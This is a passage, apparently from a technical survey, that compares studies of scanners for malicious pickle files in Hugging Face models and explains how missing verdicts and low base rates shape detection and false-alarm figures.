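| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's models | 255 | 7.5% |
| Qin and colleagues, their PickleBench | 959 | 28.7% |
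| Ohayon and colleagues, their own files | 648 | 100% |

The first row is low because the team had chosen models without warnings. The last row suggests that Ohayon and colleagues did the opposite and gathered many of their files because scanners had flagged them. The fourth row seems to reflect a stricter way of counting. PickleBench includes PickleBall's harmless models, and its totals imply that Qin and colleagues counted nearly 100 false alarms among those models, while Ali and Case counted 16. Qin and colleagues most likely treated PickleScan's milder "suspicious" verdict as an alarm.

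Tests of the same scanner on the same models sometimes produce very different results. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless model in PickleBall's collection, while two other teams reported that it flagged 16. Ali and Case found that Fickling caught two of the collection's 84 malicious models, while the RE-MOAT team found that it caught all of them. Fickling can either analyse a file or protect the loader, and the two teams may have used different modes. A detection rate means little without the test set, scanner version and settings.

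### Files that get no verdict

Lan and colleagues examined how often scanners fail to reach a verdict, which most of these scores don't show. They built pickle and PyTorch files and grouped near-identical ones into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 families. Those verdicts were all correct, so its F1, which leaves out the other 68 families, was 100%.

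A repository can't leave them out, because it has to show something beside each file. The results allow a comparison of the two possible rules:

| Scanner and rule | Malicious families caught, of 70 | Harmless families flagged, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, no verdict treated as safe | 22 | 0 |
| ModelScan, no verdict treated as unsafe | 70 | 20 |
| ModelAudit alone | 70 | 60 |
| ModelAudit, ModelScan and Fickling together | 70 | 60 |

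A perfect score drops to a detection rate of 31% if a missing verdict is treated as safe. If it is treated as unsafe, the scanner catches everything but also flags 31% of the harmless families.

Combining scanners also covered the 48 malicious families for which ModelScan returned no verdict, since ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all of them. But Fickling flagged every family it judged, harmless or not, and ModelAudit flagged nearly all of them, so these catches are weak evidence that either scanner can recognize malicious files. The combined result follows the most severe verdict, as Hugging Face's final label does, so it kept every false alarm.

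The files in this test were all artificial, and half of the families were malicious, so the percentages don't apply to a real repository. The way missing verdicts affect the calculation still applies, and 685 pickle files in a sample of popular Hugging Face models had no verdict.

### What a warning is worth

How many warnings are right depends on how rare malicious models are. Suppose that a share *p* of models is malicious, and that a scanner flags a share *s* of the malicious models and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share of flagged models that are malicious is then:

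precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, so *p* is about 0.04%. Take a scanner that catches all of them (*s* = 1) and has DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7% (*f* = 0.007). It would correctly flag 41 models and wrongly flag about 735 of the 104,959 others:

41 ÷ (41 + 735) ≈ 5%

About 19 of every 20 warnings from a scanner that never misses an attack would be wrong. If only the two models that Ali and Case call real malware count as attacks, the share of correct warnings falls to about 0.3%.

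The rates in this example come from different samples. The 41 come from a scan of many kinds of model, while DITTO's 0.7% comes from pickle files, many of them chosen because other scanners had trouble with them. DITTO also wouldn't flag a model without a pickle file. If only 9.3% of the 105,000 models had one, as in the survey of popular repositories, there would be about 68 false alarms and precision would rise to 38%, so most warnings would still be wrong.

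In the check on 10,000 models, the four static scanners together flagged 565. Eight of those were malicious, a measured precision of 1.4%.

A scanner that catches every malicious model can flag only about one in 2,600 harmless models if half its warnings are to be right. The labelled tests are too small to show whether any scanner is that accurate. A scanner with no false alarms on 959 harmless files could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, which would mean more than 300 false alarms among the 105,000 models. ModelShield's clean result on 252 models is even weaker evidence. RE-MOAT's trial is much stronger evidence because it produced no false alarms on nearly 78,000 real files, although RE-MOAT's developers judged the results themselves.

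Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanners together. One way to save time would be to run only the models that a static scanner has flagged. For the 10,000 models in their check, one copy of ModelShield would run 565 models in just under three hours, instead of all of them in about two days. It would have confirmed five of the eight malicious models and wrongly cleared the other three. Judging by its record on harmless models, it would also have cleared nearly all of the false alarms.
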